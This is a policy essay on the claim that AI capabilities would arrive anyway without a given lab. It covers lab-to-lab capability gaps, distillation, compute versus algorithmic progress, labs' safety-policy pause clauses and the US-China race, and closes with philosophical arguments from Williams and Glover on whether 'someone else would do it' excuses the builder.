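In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of the UK AI Security Institute's test networks, a small and weakly defended one. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest test network without help in every completed run. Nobody had planted a way into that network. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start.

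The two results come from different networks, so they give only an upper limit on the gap. A model that can beat the hard network could presumably beat the easy one, so OpenAI needed less than eight months, and possibly much less, to match what Anthropic's model had done in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, available by July, never beat the hard network, but that is no evidence that it would have failed on the easy one.

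Open-weight models have acquired some of these skills too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. This is easier than breaking into an unfamiliar network, because the fix points to the flaw.

A follower can also choose not to match the leader in a dangerous skill. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, though its predecessor scored only 33. A gap in general ability is therefore an unreliable guide to the gap in one dangerous skill, which depends partly on what the follower wants to build.

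### What the followers get from the leaders

The observed gaps are short partly because the followers learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider keeps up with less effort by staying close behind another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, some observers call China's strategy "fast follow", meaning that China tries to catch up in chip production while staying close behind in models.

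The best-documented form of help is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese developers had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, including 13 million collected by MiniMax. In September it reported that Alibaba had run a campaign of 151 million exchanges, which targeted software engineering and long tasks.

IFP, an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much time the exchanges saved. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. It based this partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs. The remaining 6.5 months is roughly the gap that Epoch measured.

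The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence for the 6.5 months is thin. It concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. Adding the two months for unreleased models makes the gap more than 15 months.

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious users. Anthropic thinks these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but expects distillers to find ways around them. Distillers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and they can test the code and train on whatever works. If the measures hold, the gap should widen over the next year, which would test IFP's estimate.

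Publication also saves followers time, but there is little evidence for estimating how many months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hesitated before publishing data on the company's training progress because it would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. According to ChinaTalk, a developer that waits a few months can also buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of what the first buyer paid.

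There are examples of staff moves but hardly any measurements of their effects. Irving moved to DeepMind, and several OpenAI staff who had worked on GPT-3 left to found Anthropic, taking years of unpublished experience with them. Without OpenAI, though, they might have gained some of that experience elsewhere.

Visible success also attracts investment. R1 drew money to Chinese open-weight models, and ChatGPT drew it to the whole industry after its release in November 2022. A few months after that release, one participant in an online discussion estimated the extra investment due to ChatGPT at 10 billion dollars.

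How much to add to the observed gap to account for this help depends on which developers are missing. If only Anthropic disappeared, Chinese developers could still train on OpenAI's outputs, read Google's papers and buy the same practice tasks. ChinaTalk's correction of six or seven months applies to all American developers together, and the correction for any one of them is probably much smaller.

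### Whether chips or ideas set the pace

When a laboratory disappears, rivals will buy the chips it would have used, as long as developers want more chips than manufacturers can supply. Its unpublished ideas are lost unless its staff take them elsewhere or somebody else has them too. The delay therefore depends on how much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from better methods.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said that outsiders had generally overestimated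 the compute used, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The total includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, but the largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since the claim covers only most of the models.

Better evidence comes from Kaplan's comparison of the two stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and then reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text, with errors of about 0.904 on the same measure. Yet IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than either, but scores only 137. Most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 therefore came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Reinforcement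 learning also uses compute, but OpenAI first had to find out that it was worth the compute.

Epoch's data support the same conclusion. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, took about a fifth as many and scores 146. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, although Epoch estimates, speculatively, that Grok 4 took 86 times as much compute. If the Chinese models learned from the outputs of American ones, they needed less compute partly because American developers had already used some to train theirs.

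Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold every year. At that rate, a follower with all the leader's methods but a sixteenth of its compute would take about 19 months to reach the leader's present level through better methods alone. IFP's figure of 13 months is consistent with this if the follower's compute also roughly doubles each year.

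One can use the sixfold figure to compare the loss of chips with the loss of ideas. Suppose that compute doubles every year, so that compute and better methods together multiply what the field can do by 12 each year. Suppose also that one laboratory has a quarter of the chips and contributes a quarter of the improvement in methods. If it vanishes and its rivals take over its chips, the field loses no compute, so there is no delay from that source. Even if nobody used the chips, the field would need only about six weeks to make up for them.

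Losing the ideas causes a longer delay, because the loss builds up. If nobody replaces the laboratory's contribution, better methods raise efficiency by a factor of 3.8 a year instead of 6. The field then needs about 29 months to make the progress it would otherwise have made in 24, a delay of five months. Progress that would have taken four years is delayed by more than ten months. The quarter shares are invented, and rivals would surely find some of the missing ideas, so the true delay would be shorter.

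Access to chips can also affect which ideas a laboratory finds. Some methods help substantially only in very large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10 per cent in a small training run and a factor of four in a large one. A laboratory with few chips might try such a technique and drop it. ChinaTalk cites a similar argument by Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better methods faster, since those with more can run more experiments. So rivals that took over a missing laboratory's chips might also find some of its ideas. This becomes more likely as AI systems do more of the research, because the same chips can run those systems.

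### Guesses about whole laboratories

Several people have guessed how much later AI would have developed without a particular product or company. Most of these guesses are opinions from forum discussions, and none includes a worked-out model. They are still worth comparing because they differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Paul Christiano helped develop training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. OpenAI used this method to make ChatGPT. In early 2023 Christiano argued that the work had done little to speed up AI, because simpler methods were nearly as good at the time and other developers would have adopted this one as it became more valuable. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had sped up AI by only one to four weeks, though he accepted that it might have raised investment in AI by 2 to 5 per cent.

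His opponent thought eight to sixteen weeks was more likely. On that view, much of the new money would go to companies aiming directly at general AI, where a dollar speeds up progress perhaps three to five times as much as elsewhere. There was also some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between Microsoft and Google much worse.

| What would have been missing | Guess at the delay | What the guess assumes |
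|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | 1 to 4 weeks (Christiano) | The extra money was a small part of the total |
| ChatGPT's release | 8 to 16 weeks (forum comment) | The extra money went to the most ambitious developers |
| Anthropic, over nine months in 2022 and 2023 | 3 to 5 months (forum comment) | Competition made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early |
| The AI safety community that helped inspire DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | Under 4 years, or about 5 (two forum comments) | Others would have tried large models once chips were cheap enough |
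| DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, if all three stopped | 5 to 10 years (forum comment) | Everyone else is copying them or pursuing dead ends |

One good objection raised to the guess about Anthropic is that, as with GPT-3, later systems need not have been delayed by as many months, because OpenAI would have continued its research while it held ChatGPT back. The same objection applies to the first two rows. The estimate also covers a period when Anthropic had hardly any products, so it is weak evidence of the company's effect in 2026, when it led several rankings.

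The guess of under four years is based on the falling price of chips. Even if nobody had tried to build very large models in 2020, hardware would have kept getting cheaper, and whoever tried later could have moved faster. The person who guessed five years also thought somebody would have tried within a decade. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly latecomers would have caught up, which nobody has tested.

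The guess of five to ten years is about future systems, and it depends on how fast the other developers would go with nobody to follow. The measured gaps are much shorter, but they are between developers who can all build large models and who had others to follow. Meta's Muse Spark was only two months behind the first model with a higher score on Epoch's index, and xAI and several Chinese companies were within a year of the leaders.

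Suppose the remaining developers are seven months behind and would advance half as fast on their own. They would take 16 months to reach a capability that the leaders would have reached in one, a delay of 15 months. The delay grows to a little over four years if the leaders would have needed three years, and to more than six if they would have needed five. A delay of five to ten years is therefore possible for a distant goal if the remaining developers depend on the leaders that heavily, but it is much too long an estimate for anything the leaders are about to build.

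ChinaTalk's estimate gives some support to the half-speed assumption, since it implies that following the Americans roughly halves China's lag. It supports the assumption less strongly for the other American companies, which have more chips and could hire many of the people who left the three laboratories. Removing a single laboratory should cause a far shorter delay, because the other two would still advance the frontier and everyone else could still follow them. A reasonable guess is a few months for most capabilities and perhaps a year for an unexpected idea like the one behind o1.

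## How developers and governments use the claim to justify building

Losing one AI laboratory would probably delay most capabilities by a few months. People who run such laboratories often argue from this kind of claim, usually without the number, that they should carry on. Written out in full, the argument goes:

1. The capability is coming whether or not we build it.
2. If we held back, it would come only a little later.
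3. We would handle it better than whoever took our place.
4. So we should build it.

The first premise needs evidence that enough other people are able and willing to do the work, and the history of invention supplies a fair amount of it for important technologies. The second needs an estimate of the absence delay for a particular capability, not just the observed gap. The third needs a comparison between the builder's precautions and those of the rival that would otherwise have got there first. If that rival is about as careful as the builder, a comparison with the most reckless company in the field is irrelevant.

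Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on how much a delay is worth. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if the rival builds the technology now, r the risk if we build it, v the amount by which each year of delay would lower the risk, and D the absence delay in years. Holding back leaves a risk of R − vD and building leaves a risk of r, so building is safer only if

R − r > vD

Suppose R is 10 per cent, r is 8 per cent, and a year's delay would lower the risk by 3 percentage points. Better handling then lowers the risk by 2 points, as much as eight months of delay would. Building is safer if the actor's absence would delay the technology by three months (a risk of 8 per cent against 9.25), but holding back is safer if it would delay it by a year (7 per cent against 8). These figures are invented, but anyone who calls a delay too small to matter is assuming some such break-even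 point.

The calculation also assumes that the builder replaces the rival. In AI, the rival usually builds a very similar system a few months later, so both systems exist and the builder's precautions cover only one.

### Two companies founded on the argument

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI, with some sort of non-profit to make the technology belong to the world. Musk thought the idea was probably worth a conversation, and the two men launched OpenAI with others that December.

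Altman's email contains the first premise and half of the third. He did not explain what Google would do badly, estimate when it would succeed, or consider whether a new competitor would make it move faster. The second premise proved doubtful, since OpenAI probably led to models like GPT-3 arriving about a year earlier.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI took the third premise seriously by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building general AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, so it would presumably judge for itself which rivals qualified. It also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

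Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 on similar reasoning. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its strategy a calculated bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that a company that built carefully could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. He admits that a company has most influence on others when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field.

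Amodei's version of the claim is unusually clear about the counterfactual, which is a world where Anthropic never existed. In that world, some of Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful. Amodei points to the revenue and commercial lead that Anthropic has given up for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence of good intentions, but they don't show how the other companies would have behaved without Anthropic.

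### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

The promise always had an exception for competitors. Williams and Freund trace it through the successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it also required Anthropic to press the US government to act.

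Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

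Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company. RAND, for instance, considers security against the most capable governments "currently not possible". But a developer that cannot make its models safe enough has a reason to stop, so it still needs the claim about competitors to justify continuing.

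The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps the same reasoning. Its Appendix A lists what Anthropic promises to do in three situations that depend on competitors. The first two involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

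| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
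| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have no significant lead, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from the second promise. The leading American companies have recently been weeks or a few months apart, so it would be hard to find clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up.

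Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated AI research, judging by the models it expects to build. The day before, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause when its rules do not require it to, and in version 3.4 of those rules it says it would strongly consider doing so. But outsiders can hold a company to a promise to pause much more easily than to a statement that it would consider pausing.

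### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

OpenAI's clause is narrower. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and share information to show that it is.

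If two companies followed this rule and knew each other's safeguards, neither could cause the other to weaken them, because the more careful company would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's, and the other would have no excuse to weaken its own. But if each underestimates the other's safeguards, both can weaken their own in turn. This is a real danger, since OpenAI acknowledges in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

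Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework may depend on what others do. It gave no test for when that would apply.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless slowed down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and had earlier held back its Mythos model from February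 to June. Amodei thought holding back Mythos had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that a leading developer will fall behind if it stops alone, since both companies still led the rankings in November. But Anthropic's delays lasted only weeks or months, and it might have lost its place at the frontier if they had lasted much longer.

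### The argument about China

Governments use the same argument with countries in place of companies. In its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration wrote that the United States was racing to achieve global dominance in the technology. Two months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had said he worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also warns that not building AI may hand it to authoritarian powers.

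The second premise is weaker for a country than for a company. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be more than a year behind without any American developers to learn from. The third premise is stronger for people who think it matters greatly whether a democracy or a dictatorship controls the most powerful AI. For them, R in the formula includes the danger from a rival government's use of the technology as well as the danger of accidents.

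A lead also gives a country time to work on safety. If American developers paused and China kept up its pace, China would close the present gap in about seven months, since it could keep learning from existing American models until then. After that it would have nobody to follow. If it then advanced at half speed, a pause of nineteen months in total would leave the United States six months behind, though still with far more computing power.

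The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei rejects a pause but wants a slower pace, provided China does not overtake the United States and its allies. To protect the lead, he would restrict chip exports and make American models harder to steal or distil. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers the lead larger than Amodei does, especially when judged by China's ability to push the frontier forward by itself. They disagree largely about how much of the lead the United States can safely give up.

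It is also uncertain whether China would keep going if the United States stopped. American officials have both overestimated and underestimated rivals before, and China's decision may depend partly on what it sees the United States do. The two governments have started to talk, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It still isn't safe to assume that China would stop, but the United States would have to propose a joint slowdown to find out.

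Altman said in September 2026 that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The word "American" leaves open what pressure from China might justify.

### Whether a pause stores up a larger jump

Some people defend building now even though they accept that everyone might stop. They worry that chips and ideas would pile up during a pause, and that developers could then use them all at once when work resumed. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition to general AI is better than a sudden one because people and institutions need time to adjust. It also suggested that reaching general AI sooner might make later progress more gradual, since fewer unused chips would have accumulated.

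Suppose, as before, that each year compute doubles and better methods multiply its effect by six, so the field can do 12 times as much as the year before. If all developers stop training frontier models for a year, and what they could do grows by a factor of A in that time, the jump when the pause ends is worth 12 × ln A / ln 12 months of normal progress.

| What continues during the year | Growth by the end | Sudden jump, in months of normal progress | Lasting delay |
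|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods at full speed | 12 times | 12 | none |
| Chips at full speed, methods at half speed | 4.9 times | 7.7 | 4.3 months |
| Both at half speed | 3.5 times | 6 | 6 months |
| Chips only | 2 times | 3.3 | 8.7 months |

The jump and the lasting delay always add up to the length of the pause, so a year's pause cannot cause a jump of more than a year's normal progress unless stopping makes chips or ideas arrive faster. The size of the jump depends mostly on how much research continues, because better methods contribute more to it than better chips do. Some of that research would probably stall, since some ideas can be shown to work only in very large models.

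Even in the first row, people get a year to study the existing models before the jump, and governments could require developers to make the jump in several steps. Without such a rule, each developer would have a reason to use everything at once to get ahead. The argument therefore supports planning how a pause would end, and is a good objection to a pause without such a plan.

How much people could learn in that year also depends on the models they have. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two, spent on making AI safe, could greatly reduce the risk. This view can justify having built the current models, but it also makes v in the formula large from now on, which is a reason to count even short delays.

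The accumulation argument fits poorly with the claim that someone else would build the technology anyway. If rivals carried on, they would use new chips and ideas as they appeared, so these would not pile up and cause a sudden jump later. The jump could happen only if everyone stopped, and then nobody would take the builder's place.

### What the careful builder can achieve

Defenders of companies like Anthropic can argue that the second premise understates these companies' influence, because a frontier developer also changes how its rivals behave. Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and note that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in letting outside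 evaluators work inside the company.

Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. A small research institute could not exert this pressure, because it would not compete for the same people.

The other main benefit is safety research. Some failures appear only in the most capable models, and a developer can examine how it trained its own model in ways outsiders usually can't. If a safety-minded company stopped building these models, it would lose this access, and the rivals that still had it might be less interested in using it.

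To be consistent, anyone who argues that others would have built Anthropic's models should also ask whether others would have produced these benefits. Someone else might have written the safety policies. METR, which evaluates AI models, was promoting the idea in 2023, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. Anthropic probably still made the policies arrive sooner and in more detail.

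Williams and Freund, who work at the research institute GovAI but wrote in a personal capacity, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. They thought it made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have credibly warned everyone else. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the commitment and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits, particularly as it now has to publish regular reports on its overall risks and the reasons for its decisions.

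That is a sensible judgement about a promise the company was not going to keep, but it gives less support to the decision not to keep it. Whether that decision was justified depends on what a pause would have achieved.

### How the claim recruits competitors

If people believe that a technology will be built whether or not they build it, more of them will start building it. Altman proposed OpenAI because Google was ahead. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. Each new founder could truthfully say that others were already building, and each new company strengthened that argument for the next founder.

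In the race model with constant hazard rates, companies that each make a small difference can together make a much larger one. Suppose there are four equal companies and the average wait is two years. If any one had stayed out, the average wait would have been eight months longer, which each company can fairly call a modest difference. If three had stayed out, it would have been eight years, or six years longer. Each company's estimate of its own effect is correct given that the others are there, but all four estimates add up to less than three years, under half the combined effect of just three companies.

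thezvi makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy. A company that tries to lead in both capability and safety encourages others to compete in both, which is a poor bargain if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei's reply would be that competition was already under way. That was true when he founded Anthropic, but it is less of a defence of what the company has added to the competition since.

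Broken promises can also make the first two premises truer, because a developer that no longer trusts its rivals' promises has more reason to expect them to build. Anthropic's old policy led many people to expect a unilateral pause. Karnofsky (2026) accepts in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company was responsible for that impression, although it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that going back on the policy made future agreements between laboratories and governments harder.

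The people who decide whether the claim is true usually profit from it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve its risk reports. The board and a trust that oversees the company must also approve them when the comparison with competitors plays a major role. These approvals are a check, but the company has also had public shareholders who want it to grow since it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A motive does not make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for numbers, and neither Altman's email nor the Responsible Scaling Policy includes an estimate of how long the delay would be.

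### The case for inevitability

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, made the broadest version of the claim in 2025. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil compared humanity to a stream flowing downhill rather than a captain steering a ship. They argued that inventions appear once the necessary earlier ones exist, and that competition then forces everyone to adopt whatever works. As evidence that inventions arise this way, they pointed to simultaneous discoveries and to the cities, roads and schools that Spaniards found in Mexico, which had developed separately for thousands of years. They argued that people can only choose whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about, and they think hastening it would be better.

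Simultaneous discoveries are less common than this suggests, even among the major inventions that Potter counted. The comparison with Mexico is good evidence that separate societies often arrive at similar things, but not that they do so at similar times. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia around 3200 BC and in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years later. Before the Spaniards came, people in Mexico put wheels on toys but, as far as anyone knows, not on carts.

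In their conclusion, the founders also concede more than they seem to intend. If people can hasten automation, its date depends on what they do, and those who don't want it sooner can help delay it by doing something else. The essay supports the first premise but offers little support for the second, so a reader could accept all of it and still think ten more years of preparation were worth having.

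The researcher Katja Grace had already collected examples against the claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). People have slowed down or largely avoided human cloning, genetic modification of humans, geoengineering and the development of new recreational drugs. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA while they agreed on safety rules. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about half a million people a year.

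Geoengineering and cloning are weak comparisons, because few people stood to make much money from them. The vaccine is a better one, since it would have been very valuable and no treaty stopped other countries from developing it. Genetic modification of humans is better still, because it could give a country a competitive advantage, yet no government seems to be racing to use it. China imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

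AI will be harder to restrain than any of the technologies Grace describes, because it already earns its developers billions and companies in several countries can build it. But people delayed many of those technologies for decades without worldwide enforcement. These delays show that commercial or national advantage does not always determine when a technology arrives, which is enough to refute the general claim that its arrival is inevitable. They are much weaker evidence that people will delay AI too.

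### What a developer would have to publish

Anthropic requires itself to publish part of what outsiders would need to judge the claim. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. It does not have to estimate how much its absence would delay the technology.

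To make the claim checkable, a developer would have to name a capability and forecast, before releasing a model, when the first rival would match it if the developer went ahead and if it held back. For example, it might expect a rival to match the model three to six months after a release, but in five to ten months if there were no release. Only the forecast for the choice the developer actually makes can be tested. But a developer that had correctly forecast many times how soon rivals would match its releases would deserve more trust about when they would get there without a release.

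It would also have to explain the difference between the two forecasts, including how much its papers, its models' outputs and the publicity around a release help others. To support the third premise, it could let the same outside testers examine its safeguards and those of the rival most likely to replace it. And it would have to state the longest absence delay it would consider too short to change its decision.

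Some of this would be risky to publish. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic redacted a lot when METR studied the pace of research at the company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining what drove the speed-up could show others how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A developer could instead leave dated forecasts with an outside evaluator, who would publish them once a rival had caught up.

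The same arrangement would help outsiders verify pauses. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training its next model, so outsiders have only the company's word that the date moved. An evaluator who had recorded the date beforehand could confirm the change. The longest delay a developer would be willing to ignore does not need this protection, because it reveals nothing about how the developer trains its models.

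## Whether "someone else would have done it" excuses the builder

Suppose forecasts like these, left by a developer with an evaluator, showed convincingly that the developer's rivals would have built the same thing at almost the same time. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this kind of fact excuses the person who does the work, mostly using the example of a chemist who needs a job.

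Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, imagined George, a man who has just finished a doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will certainly go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously.

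Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's welfare. Williams thought they would say that George should obviously take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Anthropic's case for building frontier AI has the same form.

Williams thought this answer was wrong for George. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves, so other people's bad plans can determine what a good person must do. On their view, George could have refused if the other candidate had been lazy. Williams found it absurd to expect someone to drop a conviction he has built his life around because somebody else's plans have changed which choice leads to the best outcome. He called this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

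A utilitarian could count George's misery at work against his taking the job, but it would be only one man's misery, and irrational if taking the job was right. Williams argues that George's reluctance is a judgement that the work is wrong, so it makes no sense to weigh it as if it were merely an unpleasant feeling.

Another of Williams's examples shows the limits of the objection. A captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim will shoot the other one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. He suggested it might matter that the captives are real people standing in front of Jim, while a weapon's victims are hypothetical or far away. But that difference matters little to the victims if the weapon is used. Integrity also gives a reason to refuse only to people with the relevant convictions, like George,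 and not to a chemist who never minded weapons research.

### When making no difference is a defence

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) took the weapons scientist's defence more seriously. The defence seems to excuse far too much, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, but people who judge acts by their consequences find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

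Glover first dealt with people who say their acts make only a tiny difference. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. There are a hundred villagers, and each bowl holds a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, though the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover answers that when harm is a matter of degree, a person who contributes a hundredth of it is responsible for a hundredth. By the same reasoning, a developer that brings a dangerous technology forward by a week can't dismiss that week as negligible. If 52 developers each did the same, the technology would arrive a year early.

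The weapons scientist claims to make no difference at all, like someone who casts an extra vote for a candidate who has already won. A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejected this reply because a fair version of the question has to include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If every qualified scientist took such a job under that condition, nothing would change.

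Glover thought side effects were a better objection. The scientist could look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not bother to do. Refusing the job on principle may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, which failing to get the job would not do. Someone who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive people for years, and may become dishonest in other ways too.

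Williams doubted that George's example would influence anyone, because George was not a public figure. Whether a refusal influences others is a factual question, and the answer depends on who refuses. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos was unlikely to influence his colleagues, because he had to keep his reasons secret. If a leading AI company refused to build something and explained why, its staff, investors and rivals would all hear about it.

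Still, Glover accepted that side effects are sometimes too weak to justify refusing. He described a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. If taking the job has better consequences overall, Glover thought, the scientist should take it. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. People who follow it avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer the consequences. Glover could admire their character and still think they had decided wrongly. He added, half in jest, that when the argument is sound it may be better not to say so in public.

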